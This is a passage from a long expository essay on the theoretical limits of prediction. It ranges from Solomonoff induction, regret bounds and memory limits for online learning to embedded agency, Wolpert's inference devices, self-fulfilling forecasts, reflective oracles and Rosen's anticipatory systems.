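additional errors, where *E* is the expected number of errors of the informed forecaster. *H* is at most about 0.69 times the complexity of the true probabilities in bits, if we ignore a constant. For a complexity of 100 bits, an informed forecaster that makes 10,000 errors is ahead of Solomonoff's predictor by fewer than 1,250, or 12%. By the time it has made a million errors, its lead is below 12,000, or 1.2%.

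Solomonoff's predictor escapes the diagonal argument because it isn't computable. No program can determine in general whether another program will print any more symbols, so none can compute the predictor's weights. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg considers whether approximating the predictor would suffice. A program can calculate better and better approximations to each forecast, but it can't determine how close they are. The forecast is due before the next symbol appears, so the forecaster has to stop at some point and use its current approximation. If a program decides when to stop, the forecaster is computable again, and some sequence defeats it. If no program could make that decision, no machine could follow the method.

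### Do such sequences occur without an opponent?

The diagonal argument proves that for every computable predictor there is a computable sequence that defeats it. But no computable sequence defeats every computable predictor. As Legg notes, if a program prints a sequence, another program can predict it by counting the symbols so far and running the first program one symbol further. This predictor never makes a mistake, although writing it requires knowing the sequence.

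However, one sequence can defeat every predictor below a given size. To construct it, Legg combines all predictors shorter than *n* bits into a larger one, which always makes the same prediction as whichever of them has made the fewest errors so far. Each term of the sequence is the opposite of what this larger predictor predicts, so at every step the predictor with the best record makes another error. Since there are only finitely many of these predictors, they all keep making errors without limit, and none ever learns the sequence.

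Such a sequence seems unlikely to occur in nature. Legg proved that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute, once *n* is large enough. A sequence that defeats all small predictors must therefore take at least 2^*n* steps for infinitely many *n*, which makes it practically impossible to generate. But the short predictor is just as impractical. To predict the 51st symbol, it runs about 2^51 programs for up to 2^51 steps each, which could take 160,000 years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second.

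A real agent has to forecast much faster, which makes the sequences that defeat it easier to produce. Legg points out that his argument also applies to computing time, because flipping a guess takes almost no time. For any predictor, a program that runs only slightly longer can compute the same guess and output the opposite.

Whether this happens without an opponent depends on how simple the predictor is. Many simple rules fail on common patterns. Someone who expects a bakery to do each day what it did the day before will be wrong every day if it opens on alternate days. A complicated predictor would be wrong a thousand times in a row only by an extraordinary coincidence, unless something worked out its guesses, as a goalkeeper tries to do with a penalty taker, or reacted to them, as traffic does to a published forecast.

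Carnap gave a similar reply to Putnam, whose example was a sequence of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam had argued that existing methods of science could discover this pattern, so an adequate formula should be able to as well. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, so a method of prediction doesn't have to be able to learn it. He was willing to require a method to learn only laws under which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam seems right about what scientists could discover, but Carnap's reply shows that the practical importance of the argument depends on which sequences an agent is likely to meet.

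### No free lunch

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem for learning seems to make the problem worse. If we average over all possible worlds with equal weight, every predictor does equally well on observations it hasn't yet seen. We can check this for sequences of 0s and 1s by counting.

When a deterministic predictor guesses a sequence of ten 0s and 1s one symbol at a time, each guess can be marked right or wrong. Anyone who has the predictor and the ten marks can reconstruct the sequence, so no two sequences produce the same marks. There are 1,024 sequences and 1,024 possible patterns of marks, so each pattern occurs exactly once. Every such predictor is therefore always right on one sequence, always wrong on one, and right exactly five times on 252. Averaged over all 1,024 sequences, every predictor gets five out of ten guesses right, including one that always guesses 0.

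This result depends entirely on giving all sequences the same probability, which amounts to assuming that each symbol comes from a fair coin toss. Under that assumption, there is no pattern for a predictor to learn. In the imaginary town, where four days in five are like the day before, there is a pattern, and the rule "tomorrow will be like today" is right 80% of the time, while the opposite rule is right 20% of the time.

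An equal average also gives almost no weight to worlds with any pattern. Of all the sequences of 1,000 symbols, fewer than one in a million have a program more than 20 bits shorter than the sequence, because there are too few short programs. The theorem therefore leaves open whether learning works in the world we live in. It shows that no predictor is better than another unless we assume that some worlds are more likely than others. Sterkenburg describes a common view among philosophers that nobody can justify such an assumption in any absolute sense.

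### Choosing the forecast at random

In the diagonal argument, the opponent can work out exactly what the predictor will do. Guessing at random removes part of this advantage. Legg notes that the opponent can still calculate which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and choose that one. But a predictor that tosses a fair coin will be right half the time, whereas any deterministic predictor would always be wrong.

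Randomness makes a much bigger difference to calibration. Oakes had shown that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated in every world. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses forecasts at random can be calibrated to within any margin it chooses, even against an opponent who knows its rule and all its past forecasts. However, the opponent must choose each day's weather before seeing that day's random draw.

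In a simple version that Foster published in 1999, the forecaster uses only round figures such as 0%, 10% and 20%. For each figure, it records how many more or fewer rainy days there have been than its forecasts implied. Suppose there have been six more rainy days than implied after forecasts of 40%, and three fewer after forecasts of 50%. The forecaster then chooses its next forecast at random, with a one-third probability of 40% and a two-thirds probability of 50%.

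If it rains, a forecast of 40% would increase the surplus there, while a forecast of 50% would reduce the shortfall there. If it stays dry, both effects reverse. The forecaster draws between the two figures with odds inversely proportional to their errors, so on average the effects almost cancel in either kind of weather, and the opponent gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The small remainder depends on the gap between the figures, so the forecaster can reduce it by using a finer scale.

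The forecaster can always find either a forecast with no error or two neighbouring forecasts where rain has come too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Rain can't be too rare after forecasts of 0% or too frequent after forecasts of 100%, so somewhere between them the error must reach zero or switch from too much rain to too little. An opponent who saw which forecast was randomly drawn before choosing the weather could still make it rain after every low forecast and stay dry after every high one.

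But a calibrated forecaster may know very little. The memoryless gadget is perfectly calibrated in its town because it always forecasts a 50% chance of rain and half the days are wet. Foster and Vohra's result guarantees that a forecaster can avoid giving probabilities that are persistently too high or too low, but not that its forecasts will be useful. It also shows that good calibration is weak evidence that a forecaster understands the weather.

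### Keeping up with the best expert

A forecaster can also aim to do almost as well as the best of a fixed group of experts. An expert can be a person, a program or a rule such as "always guess 0". The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus that of the expert that ends up with the lowest loss. For example, if each wrong guess adds one point of loss, a forecaster that makes 3,100 errors has a regret of 100 when the best expert makes 3,000.

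Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the weighted-majority method for this problem in 1989. In its randomised form, all *N* experts start with a weight of 1. Each day the forecaster picks an expert at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights, and follows its advice. It then multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by $e^{-\eta}$, where η is a small number that determines how fast the forecaster reacts. After *T* days its expected regret is at most

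$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

To derive this, we can compare two limits on the total weight. It can't fall below the weight of the best expert, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ after $L^*$ errors. But it shrinks every day by an amount that depends on the forecaster's own chance of being wrong, so if the forecaster expected to make many more errors than the best expert, the total would fall too far. The first term in the formula is large if the forecaster takes too long to find the good experts, and the second is large if it overreacts to single errors. The best choice of η makes the two equal, which gives

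$$\text{regret}\le\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

With 100 experts and 10,000 days, the forecaster reduces an expert's weight by about 6% for each error. It can expect to make at most 152 more errors than the best expert, or about one every 66 days. With 10,000 experts, the limit rises only to 215. Over a million days with 100 experts, it is 1,517, so the average number of extra errors per day falls towards zero. These limits hold whatever the world does, as long as an opponent can't see each day's random draw in advance.

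The random draw is essential here too. Suppose there are only two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. If the forecaster is deterministic, an opponent can make it wrong on all 10,000 days. One of the experts must be right on at least half of those days, so the forecaster's regret is at least 5,000. With the randomised method it is at most 59.

A forecaster with low regret can still make many errors if its experts are poor. If the best of the 100 experts is wrong on 4,900 of the 10,000 days, the guarantee allows the forecaster 5,052 errors, more than the 5,000 it would expect from tossing a coin. In the world that repeats 0, 0, 1, a forecaster who always guesses 0 has no regret against the two constant experts, although a machine with three states could avoid every error. Regret compares a forecaster only with the experts it has, whereas excess error compares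 it with the best forecast anyone could make.

For probability forecasts under log loss, the guarantee is much stronger, and the forecaster doesn't need to choose at random. It starts by giving *N* experts equal weights and announces the weighted average of their probabilities. After each observation, it multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened. The forecaster then gives any whole sequence at least 1/*N* of the probability that the best expert gave it. With 100 experts, its total loss is therefore at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, above that of the best expert, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg uses the same argument for a mixture of all computable forecasters, which has this kind of guarantee on every possible sequence but isn't computable.

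The opponent who makes it rain after every forecast of 50% or less can still make the forecaster who averages the experts lose at least one bit a day. Over 10,000 days the forecaster would lose at least 10,000 bits, so each of the 100 experts must have lost at least 9,993. The opponent can therefore only do this with weather that none of the experts predicts well.

### Regret with a small memory

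The weighted-majority method stores a weight for every expert, which is impossible for an agent with more experts than it can remember. Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues (2022), in *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem*, proved that an agent with too little memory must pay for it. If it can store *S* bits from one day to the next, its regret over *T* days with *n* experts is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nT}{S}}$$

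up to a constant. To achieve the lowest possible regret, the agent therefore needs an amount of memory that grows in proportion to the number of experts. This limit doesn't require an opponent. Srinivas and colleagues proved it for a world in which the right answers and each expert's guesses come from fixed probabilities that never change.

It was less clear whether an agent with a small memory could keep its regret low in every world. Peng and Zhang (2022), in *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space*, found a method that does so if the sequence doesn't depend on what the agent does. The agent keeps a small pool of experts and applies the weighted-majority method to them. At regular intervals it adds a few randomly chosen experts and must decide which to drop.

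Peng and Zhang's agent compares two experts only over the days they have both been in the pool. It drops the newer one if the other has done nearly as well or better over those days. If the agent instead kept the experts with the lowest average loss, a newcomer with a lucky start could displace the best expert, which might then take a long time to get back into the pool by chance.

*Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) improved the rule for dropping experts and came close to the limit Srinivas and colleagues proved. Up to logarithmic factors, an agent with a hundredth of the memory has ten times the regret. An algorithm in *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (2026) has regret of about √(*nT*) with very little memory, even though it looks at only two experts' advice a day.

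An agent like this can do almost as well as the best expert without knowing which expert that is. Peng and Zhang point out that naming even an approximately best expert takes memory proportional to the number of experts. *Lookahead identification in adversarial bandits* (2026) reports the same contrast for an agent that learns only the result of the option it chose. Testing such agents on whether they can name the best expert would greatly understate how good their decisions are.

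The average regret per day still falls towards zero in these results because the agents' memory grows with the logarithm of the number of days, which is enough to keep counts. With a fixed number of memory states, Hellman and Cover's lower limit on the error rate in telling two coins apart stays above zero. An agent with five states that bets on a coin with a 60% or 40% chance of heads picks the less likely side at least 16% of the time in the long run. Each such bet adds 0.2 expected losses, so over 10,000 tosses the agent loses about 330 more bets than someone who knows the coin. Over the same number of tosses, the weighted-majority method, with two weights stored as precisely as needed, has a regret of at most 59.

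A small memory is a greater handicap if the world responds to the agent. Peng and Rubinstein studied an opponent who sees which experts the agent has followed in the past and chooses the next losses accordingly. To keep its average regret falling towards zero, the agent needs memory for roughly √*n* of the *n* experts, or about 100 out of 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the opponent also knows the agent's probability of choosing each expert in the current round, the agent needs memory proportional to all 10,000. An agent that can store a weight for every expert has the same guarantee against all of these opponents, as long as they can't see which expert it randomly draws before they set the losses.

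## Predictors that are part of the world they predict

The guarantees for combining experts assume that a forecaster is separate from its world and that the two exchange forecasts and observations, but a real forecaster is part of its world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate the difference in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his mind, and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she can't store an accurate, detailed model of that world because she is smaller than it.

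### What fits inside the agent

Whether they are right depends on what counts as a model. A program can certainly contain a complete description of itself. An instruction in English shows how:

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A quine is a program that prints its own text. Demski and Garrabrant use the same technique to write an agent and a universe as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's text.

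An agent with finite memory can't always store a copy of everything in that memory at a given moment and still have room for a forecast. Suppose it has 100 bits and needs one for the forecast. The other 99 bits have 2^99 possible states, half as many as the whole memory, so they can't always hold a copy of it. A larger memory doesn't help, because there is then more to copy. The agent could compress the copy if half its bits were always 0, but those bits would then store nothing. The argument fails only for an infinite memory, where cell 2 could copy cell 1, cell 4 could copy cell 2, cell 6 could copy cell 3 and so on, leaving every odd-numbered cell free for other uses.

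The same count applies to the world. Its current state includes the agent's state and much more, so a finite agent has no room for an exact copy. But the world may have a short description. The rule of the Game of Life takes a few lines, and if the grid starts from a simple pattern, a small agent could store both the rule and the pattern. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Their claim therefore holds for a detailed model of the present, but not for a compressed description from which the present follows.

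Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Someone who knows the rules of chess has all the information needed to determine whether White can force a win, but still doesn't know the answer. An embedded agent faces an extra difficulty because it is part of what it is calculating. If a program tries to predict its own output by running a copy of itself, the copy starts by running another copy, and so on, so none of them ever reaches an answer.

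### Wolpert's inference devices

An agent doesn't need a detailed copy of the world to answer a yes-or-no question about it, so perhaps a clever enough machine could still answer every such question. David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorem, showed that no machine can. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, begins with the set of all histories that the laws of physics allow. Each history *u* covers the whole of space and time, so it includes the machine, the question someone asks it and the answer it gives. An inference device then consists of two functions:

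- The setup function *X*(*u*) gives the way the device is configured in history *u*, including the question.
- The conclusion function *Y*(*u*) gives its answer, yes or no.

What the device is trying to find out, such as tomorrow's weather, is a third function, Γ(*u*). The device infers Γ if for every possible value γ there is a setup *x* that guarantees a correct answer to "Does Γ equal γ?". In every history with that setup, the device must answer yes if Γ has the value γ and no if it doesn't:

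$$X(u)=x\;\Rightarrow\;\big(Y(u)=\text{yes}\iff\Gamma(u)=\gamma\big)$$

The definition is lenient, since a device gets credit even if it is right by accident. It covers observation and memory as well as prediction, because it doesn't require the answer to come before the event.

Here is a world with four possible histories:

| History | Question | Weather | Device's answer | Correct reply to "Is the device's answer no?" |
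|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be wet? | wet | yes | no |
| b | Will it be wet? | dry | no | yes |
| c | Will it be dry? | wet | no | yes |
| d | Will it be dry? | dry | yes | no |

This device infers the weather, because it answers both questions correctly whatever the weather is. If Γ is instead the device's own answer, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct reply to "Is the device's answer no?". The last column gives the correct reply, which in every row is the opposite of the device's answer. Adding histories can't change this, since any new row must have yes or no in the fourth column and the opposite in the fifth. So no device can infer its own output.

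One can disguise this question as a question about the rest of the world. The laws of physics carry each state of the universe in which a computer is displaying "yes" at eleven o'clock forward to a state at noon. Suppose the computer has to say at eleven whether the universe will be outside this set of noon states when noon comes. Wolpert shows that no program can guarantee a correct answer, however long it has to run, even if the programmer has typed the correct answer into it. Laplace couldn't get around this by building a team of intelligences with an overseer who picks the right one for each question, because the whole team counts as one device.

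The proof would hold even for a device with unlimited memory and speed in a finite, deterministic universe, so the limit comes only from the device being part of the universe it predicts.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, illustrates a related limit. Someone asks Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is thinking "no". If Bob correctly thinks "yes", Alice is also thinking "yes", so she is wrong about Bob. If Bob correctly thinks "no", Alice is also thinking "no", so she is wrong again. In general, two devices can't infer each other if any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other.

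Wolpert also defines a more demanding ability, strong inference. One device strongly infers another if it can choose any setup for the other device and still give correct answers about its output, much as a general-purpose computer can run any program on any input. No two devices can strongly infer each other. He calls a device universal if it strongly infers every other device in its universe and infers every other quantity being considered there, so a universe can have at most one universal device. This is what he means when he says that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device. A universe may still have a hierarchy of devices, each of which strongly infers those below it.

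We can learn very little from these theorems about how often an embedded agent goes wrong. They show that each device has at least one question it cannot answer, but a meteorologist has no reason to ask that question. Wolpert comments that the limits are unavoidable but "often they are not relevant", because people usually want answers to a particular set of questions. For any quantity with three or more possible values, one can define a device that infers it.

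The theorems also concern only guaranteed answers. If histories have probabilities and a device may occasionally be wrong, Wolpert shows that two devices can infer each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect. His example depends on the two setups almost always coinciding. Suppose instead that each device has two equally likely setups, independent of the other device's, and that accuracy is scored from 0 for random answers to 1 for perfect answers. Then the product of the two scores can't exceed 1/4. Both devices could score 1/2, which means being right 75% of the time.

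### A machine that does the opposite

Part of the world can be built to contradict whatever is predicted about it. For example, a box with a red light and a green light could require anyone predicting its next flash to enter the prediction, then flash the other colour. Putnam's diagonal construction has to run the predictor to find out what to contradict, but this box only has to read the prediction, so a few wires are enough to build it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a larger version, in which a mapmaker draws the final route of an unfinished road and the construction crew builds the road to prove the map wrong.

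Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that the box is compatible with determinism. The two seem to conflict because, in a deterministic world, the past fixes which light the box will flash, so Laplace's intelligence, which knows the past completely, ought to be able to predict it. Yet whichever colour the intelligence enters, the box will flash the other. If it enters "green" and the box flashes red, the past may have determined both events. The world can be deterministic, with only one possible future, even if nothing inside it can announce that future in advance.

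Part of her argument is about what a predictor inside the world could know. The laws of physics fix the future only when combined with the total state of the world. In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, settles what happens next, because the gravity of a body not on the list could change the outcome. Relativity adds a limit on how fast signals can travel. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, so a flare that erupts now can disturb a radio here in eight minutes, and nobody on Earth can know about it yet. Some of the influences on any later event are too far away for a signal from them to have reached the predictor already.

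But the prediction would fail even if the predictor had nothing left to find out. A programmer can write the box as a short program, know every line, and still predict its output wrongly. The program's output depends on the prediction, so the programmer would first have to predict their own prediction, and would have to revise that prediction as soon as they took it into account. Ismael calls this an interference effect. It disappears if the programmer enters "green" and secretly writes "red" on a piece of paper. Since the program has no hidden causes, interference seems enough to explain why the prediction fails. The limits on information instead explain why determinism gave no reason to expect a perfect predictor.

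The philosopher Michael Scriven discussed a different version in 1965. His device never receives the prediction but calculates it from the same information the predictor has, so the outcome may depend on which calculates faster. In Ismael's version, the box waits for the prediction, so the predictor can use any amount of time and computing power.

How much interference matters depends on what someone is predicting. Ismael thinks people can almost ignore it when predicting tides in New Zealand or the winner of an Oscar, but that it is everywhere in social life. Published polls affect who votes, traders act on other traders' predictions, and a person who feels disagreeable can do the opposite of what others expect.

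Interference can also make a prediction come true. If a machine has to answer the question "What answer are you about to display?", whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael sees human decisions in the same way. Someone deciding whether to go for a walk can't be wrong about what they are about to decide, so they can give whichever answer has the effects they prefer. They don't have to predict their decision, even though other people may find it hard to predict.

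### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Most of the world resists prediction less than the box does, and a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can take that into account. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can often come true even though people react to it, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year.

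Suppose people are less inclined to vote if they expect a high turnout, because a single vote then counts for less. If *f* is the published forecast, as a fraction of the electorate, let the turnout be

$$\text{turnout}=0.8-0.5f$$

A forecast of 80% would bring only 40% of people to the polls. To find a forecast that comes true, we can set turnout equal to *f* and solve, which gives *f* = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. If the forecaster publishes 53.3%, the forecast changes turnout but still comes true, because 53.3% of people vote. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

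A fixed point always exists if turnout varies continuously with the forecast. Turnout can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%, so at some forecast from 0% to 100% the two must be equal.

If the reaction has a jump, there may be no such point. Suppose 70% of people vote when the forecast is 50% or less, and 30% vote when it is higher. A forecast of 70% produces a turnout of 30%, and a forecast of 30% produces 70%. No definite forecast comes true, and the best one, 50%, misses by 20 points. Choosing at random between 50% and 51%, as in Foster's method, would make the forecasts almost right on average, but each one would still miss by at least 20 points.

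The box with the lights also has a jump, since it switches completely from one colour to the other. A box without this jump might take a forecast chance of green and then flash green with a probability of 100% minus that forecast. A forecast of 50% would be exactly right for this box. A predictor that is part of the world can therefore make a correct public forecast, depending on how the rest of the world reacts.

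A forecaster also has to find the fixed point. The simplest method is to publish the last turnout as the next forecast. With the original formula, a forecaster who starts at 80% sees turnouts of 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and 52.5%, and each forecast is half as far from the fixed point as the one before. This method fails if people react three times as strongly, so that the turnout is 1.3 − 1.5*f*, with limits at 0% and 100%. A forecast of 52% would come true, but a forecaster who starts at 50% sees turnouts of 55%, 47.5%, 58.75% and 41.9%, and the swings grow until the turnout alternates between nobody and everybody. A more cautious forecaster who moves each forecast only halfway toward the last turnout would close three quarters of the remaining gap to 52% each time.

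Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this problem for machine learning in 2020 and named it performative prediction. They proved that if a program's forecasts affect its data weakly enough, repeatedly retraining it on that data leads to a fixed point, where further retraining doesn't change the program. Engineers have long dealt with similar feedback, and Wolpert cites their adaptive control theory against earlier writers who claimed that a prediction can't allow for the effect of someone learning it.

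Even a forecast that comes true may do harm. Suppose people withdraw their money from a bank if the newspapers predict its collapse, but leave it there if they predict its survival. Either forecast will be correct, so accuracy gives the newspapers no reason to choose the one that saves the bank.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that traps itself in a similar way. It can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. Before choosing, it searches for proofs about what would follow from each choice, and it takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this would leave it with more. If the agent proved the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing," it would take the $5. The claim about the $10 would then be true in formal logic, where an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false.

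A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and the agent knows enough about its own program to prove this. According to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can also prove the statement itself. So an agent that searches long enough will find the proof and take the $5. More thought won't correct the mistake, and neither will experience, because the agent never takes the $10.

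### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

An agent that can't fit the truth into its memory can still apply Bayes' rule to the hypotheses it does have. Most guarantees for Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of those hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant write that without realizability, the agent's beliefs may swing forever, its probabilities may be miscalibrated, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may misidentify what causes what.

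In the mildest case, the agent settles on the wrong hypothesis closest to the truth. Suppose it watches a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, a 55% chance of heads and a 30% chance. Compared with the true probability, the 55% hypothesis adds an average of 0.007 bits of log loss per toss, and the 30% hypothesis adds 0.126 bits. On average, the odds in favour of 55% therefore double about every eight tosses. The agent soon becomes practically certain of 55%, and its forecasts remain five percentage points too high.

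If two wrong hypotheses are equally near, the agent never settles. Let the hypotheses be a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance, with equal weights at the start. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been:

$$\frac{P(60\%\mid\text{tosses})}{P(40\%\mid\text{tosses})}=1.5^{\,\text{heads}-\text{tails}}$$

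A surplus of 12 heads is enough to make the agent more than 99% certain that the coin favours heads. After 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, there is a 91% chance that the agent is more than 99% certain of one of its two hypotheses, both of which are false. But the surplus is bound to return to zero again and again, so the agent keeps changing its mind forever, with long periods of near certainty in between.

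The agent's forecasts of single tosses are still quite good. For a fair coin, a forecast of 60% or 40% has an average loss only 0.029 bits higher than a forecast of 50%. As with a group of experts, the agent's total loss is at most one bit more than that of the better of its two hypotheses, however many tosses there are.

That guarantee doesn't keep the agent from losing money. Suppose a casino offers $1 bets on the coin at even odds and charges 10 cents per bet. An agent convinced that heads has a 60% chance expects to make 10 cents per bet, but loses 10 cents on average. It will bet on nearly every toss, sometimes on heads and sometimes on tails, and over 10,000 tosses it will lose almost $1,000 on average.

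What is known about AIXI has a similar gap. AIXI weights its hypotheses as Solomonoff's predictor does, so its forecasts are almost as good as those of any computable predictor, even in a world that no program could generate. But the existing proofs that it acts well assume that its environment is one of its hypotheses, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. Nobody knows whether it acts well when that assumption is false.

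Realizability can fail even if an agent is uncertain only about mathematics. No computable way of assigning probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so a computable Bayesian starts without a correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant say that as such an agent learns more true theorems, its beliefs swing wildly instead of approaching reasonable estimates. Bayesians usually require that nobody can find a set of bets on which the agent is sure to lose. Logical induction, an alternative that Garrabrant and others published in 2016, weakens this requirement by considering only bets based on consequences that someone could compute quickly.

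### Agents that predict each other

AIXI's assumption fails when it meets another AIXI. AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't itself computable, so neither agent has a hypothesis that describes the other. Two ordinary programs can also fail to predict each other. If each runs the other to see what it will do, both run forever.

The difficulty is greater in a game where each player wants to outguess the other. If two players of rock-paper-scissors could each predict the other's moves better than chance, each would change its move to beat the predicted one, making the other's prediction wrong. Game theorists usually avoid this contradiction by having both players choose each move with a probability of one third. Neither can then gain by changing strategy, which is called a Nash equilibrium. But Demski and Garrabrant object that this assumes the players already know what the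 world is like, and that the harder problem is how they could learn it. Each player would need a range of hypotheses that includes the other player learning from a similar range.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a general solution, which they called reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary source of answers that any program can consult. One can ask it whether a given program, even one that consults the same oracle, will output 1 with a probability above some value. It answers yes if the probability is above that value and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

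This exception handles programs built to contradict the oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. A definite answer would always be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random, so the random answer is a fixed point.

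No real agent could use a reflective oracle, however. No computer program can do what the oracle does, and the agents that use it also need unlimited processing power. Demski and Garrabrant note that these agents know all the consequences of their beliefs, so the theory leaves out logical uncertainty.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build an embedded relative of AIXI. This agent's hypotheses are whole universes that contain it, so it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. It can consider all computable universes and gives more weight to simpler ones. Meulemans and colleagues prove that its hypotheses include the universe it is in, even when that universe contains other agents of the same kind. Its predictions therefore converge on the truth even while the other agents are learning to predict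 it.

Predicting itself also changes how the agent behaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that regards its choice as separate from the rest of the world defects, even against an exact copy of itself. The embedded agent treats its choice as evidence about its copy's choice, so it cooperates. It also tends to expect other agents to resemble it, because a universe with two similar programs has a shorter description than one with two different programs.

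Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way, since the choice has no effect on the copy. The reliance on oracles is a greater drawback for the question of limited agents. Meulemans and colleagues present their agent as an ideal. It shows that a predictor can learn to correctly predict a world that includes it, but only if its capacity is unlimited.

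### Hypotheses about part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop a different approach, called infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. They allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world, instead of enlarging the agent until one of its hypotheses describes all of it. For example, a hypothesis might specify that every second day will be dry and leave the other days open. Mathematically, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent picks the plan with the best worst case across that set.

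This would help the agent in the casino. The hypothesis "the chance of heads is always between 40% and 60%" is true of a fair coin, although "60% heads" and "40% heads" are both false. Under this hypothesis, the worst case for a bet on heads is a 40% chance of winning, which means an average loss of 30 cents including the fee. A bet on tails has the same worst case, so the agent declines both bets without needing to know the exact chance.

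But its caution can also make it miss profitable bets. If the coin landed heads 58% of the time, a bet on heads would make an average profit of 6 cents, and an agent with only this hypothesis would refuse it, however many tosses it had seen. It could add more precise hypotheses to its list, but each takes up memory, and finding the plan with the best worst case may take more computation than a small agent can do. The theory's guarantees also require at least one of the agent's partial hypotheses to be true. This is a weaker condition than realizability, because a range such as 40% to 60% is much easier to get right than a complete description of the world.

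## Biological theories of why an organism's model fails

A range such as 40% to 60% describes one feature of a coin and leaves the rest open. Organisms also rely on partial descriptions of their surroundings, though most could never state them. A plant that stops growing in late summer relies on a link between shortening days and frost. Its ancestors evolved this response through natural selection, and the plant can't check whether the link still holds.

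### Acting on a forecast

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen drafted a general theory of such models in 1979. Rosen (2012), in *Anticipatory Systems*, the second edition of the resulting book, defines an anticipatory system, strictly speaking, as one whose present change depends on future circumstances. Since the future can't act on the present, Rosen studied the closest thing that can exist, a system with an internal model of itself or its surroundings that runs ahead of events. Such a system can act now on a forecast. Louie (2010), in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, stresses that this does not violate causality. The plant reacts to the day length it senses today, not to next month's frost.

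One of Rosen's examples is forward activation, in which a substance at the start of a chain of chemical reactions speeds up an enzyme near the end. Suppose a cell takes in a nutrient and turns it into an intermediate product, which reaches the last enzyme ten minutes later. The enzyme removes the intermediate, whose level settles at

$$\text{level}=\frac{\text{amount arriving per minute}}{\text{activity of the enzyme}}$$

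If 10 units arrive per minute and the enzyme's activity is 1, the level of the intermediate is 10. Doubling the cell's nutrient intake would normally double that level. But if the extra nutrient also doubles the enzyme's activity by the time the extra material arrives, the level stays at 10. The amount of nutrient then serves as a model of what will arrive in ten minutes. The cell could instead measure the intermediate and adjust the enzyme, which engineers call feedback, but it would then react only after the level had changed.

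Vidunas (2021), in *Fictionalism of Anticipation*, objects that Rosen's definition seems to require a brain and doesn't explain how a forecast leads to a decision. He adds that no organism can have a comprehensive model of its environment, and that animals act on a few cues from a mass of information. The enzyme seems to answer the first objection, because its model is a single concentration and its chemical response requires no decision. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, also count inherited habits as models. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is in effect predicting that it will find food there, because its ancestors usually did. Vidunas's point about comprehensive models helps explain why such predictions fail, since a model built on a few cues leaves out almost everything else.

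### Why the model and the world drift apart

Rosen attributes a model's errors to the model being closed while the system it describes is open. A model contains a limited number of quantities and some rules for how they affect one another, and nothing outside it can change these quantities. The real system exchanges matter and energy with surroundings that the model omits. The two may agree at first, but each outside influence changes only the system. An agent in the Game of Life has this problem if it applies the game's rule only to its stored patch of the grid and ignores the cells beyond the edge.

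How far a model and a system drift apart depends on the system. Suppose a quantity *x* follows the rule

$$x_{t+1}=a\,x_t+w_t$$

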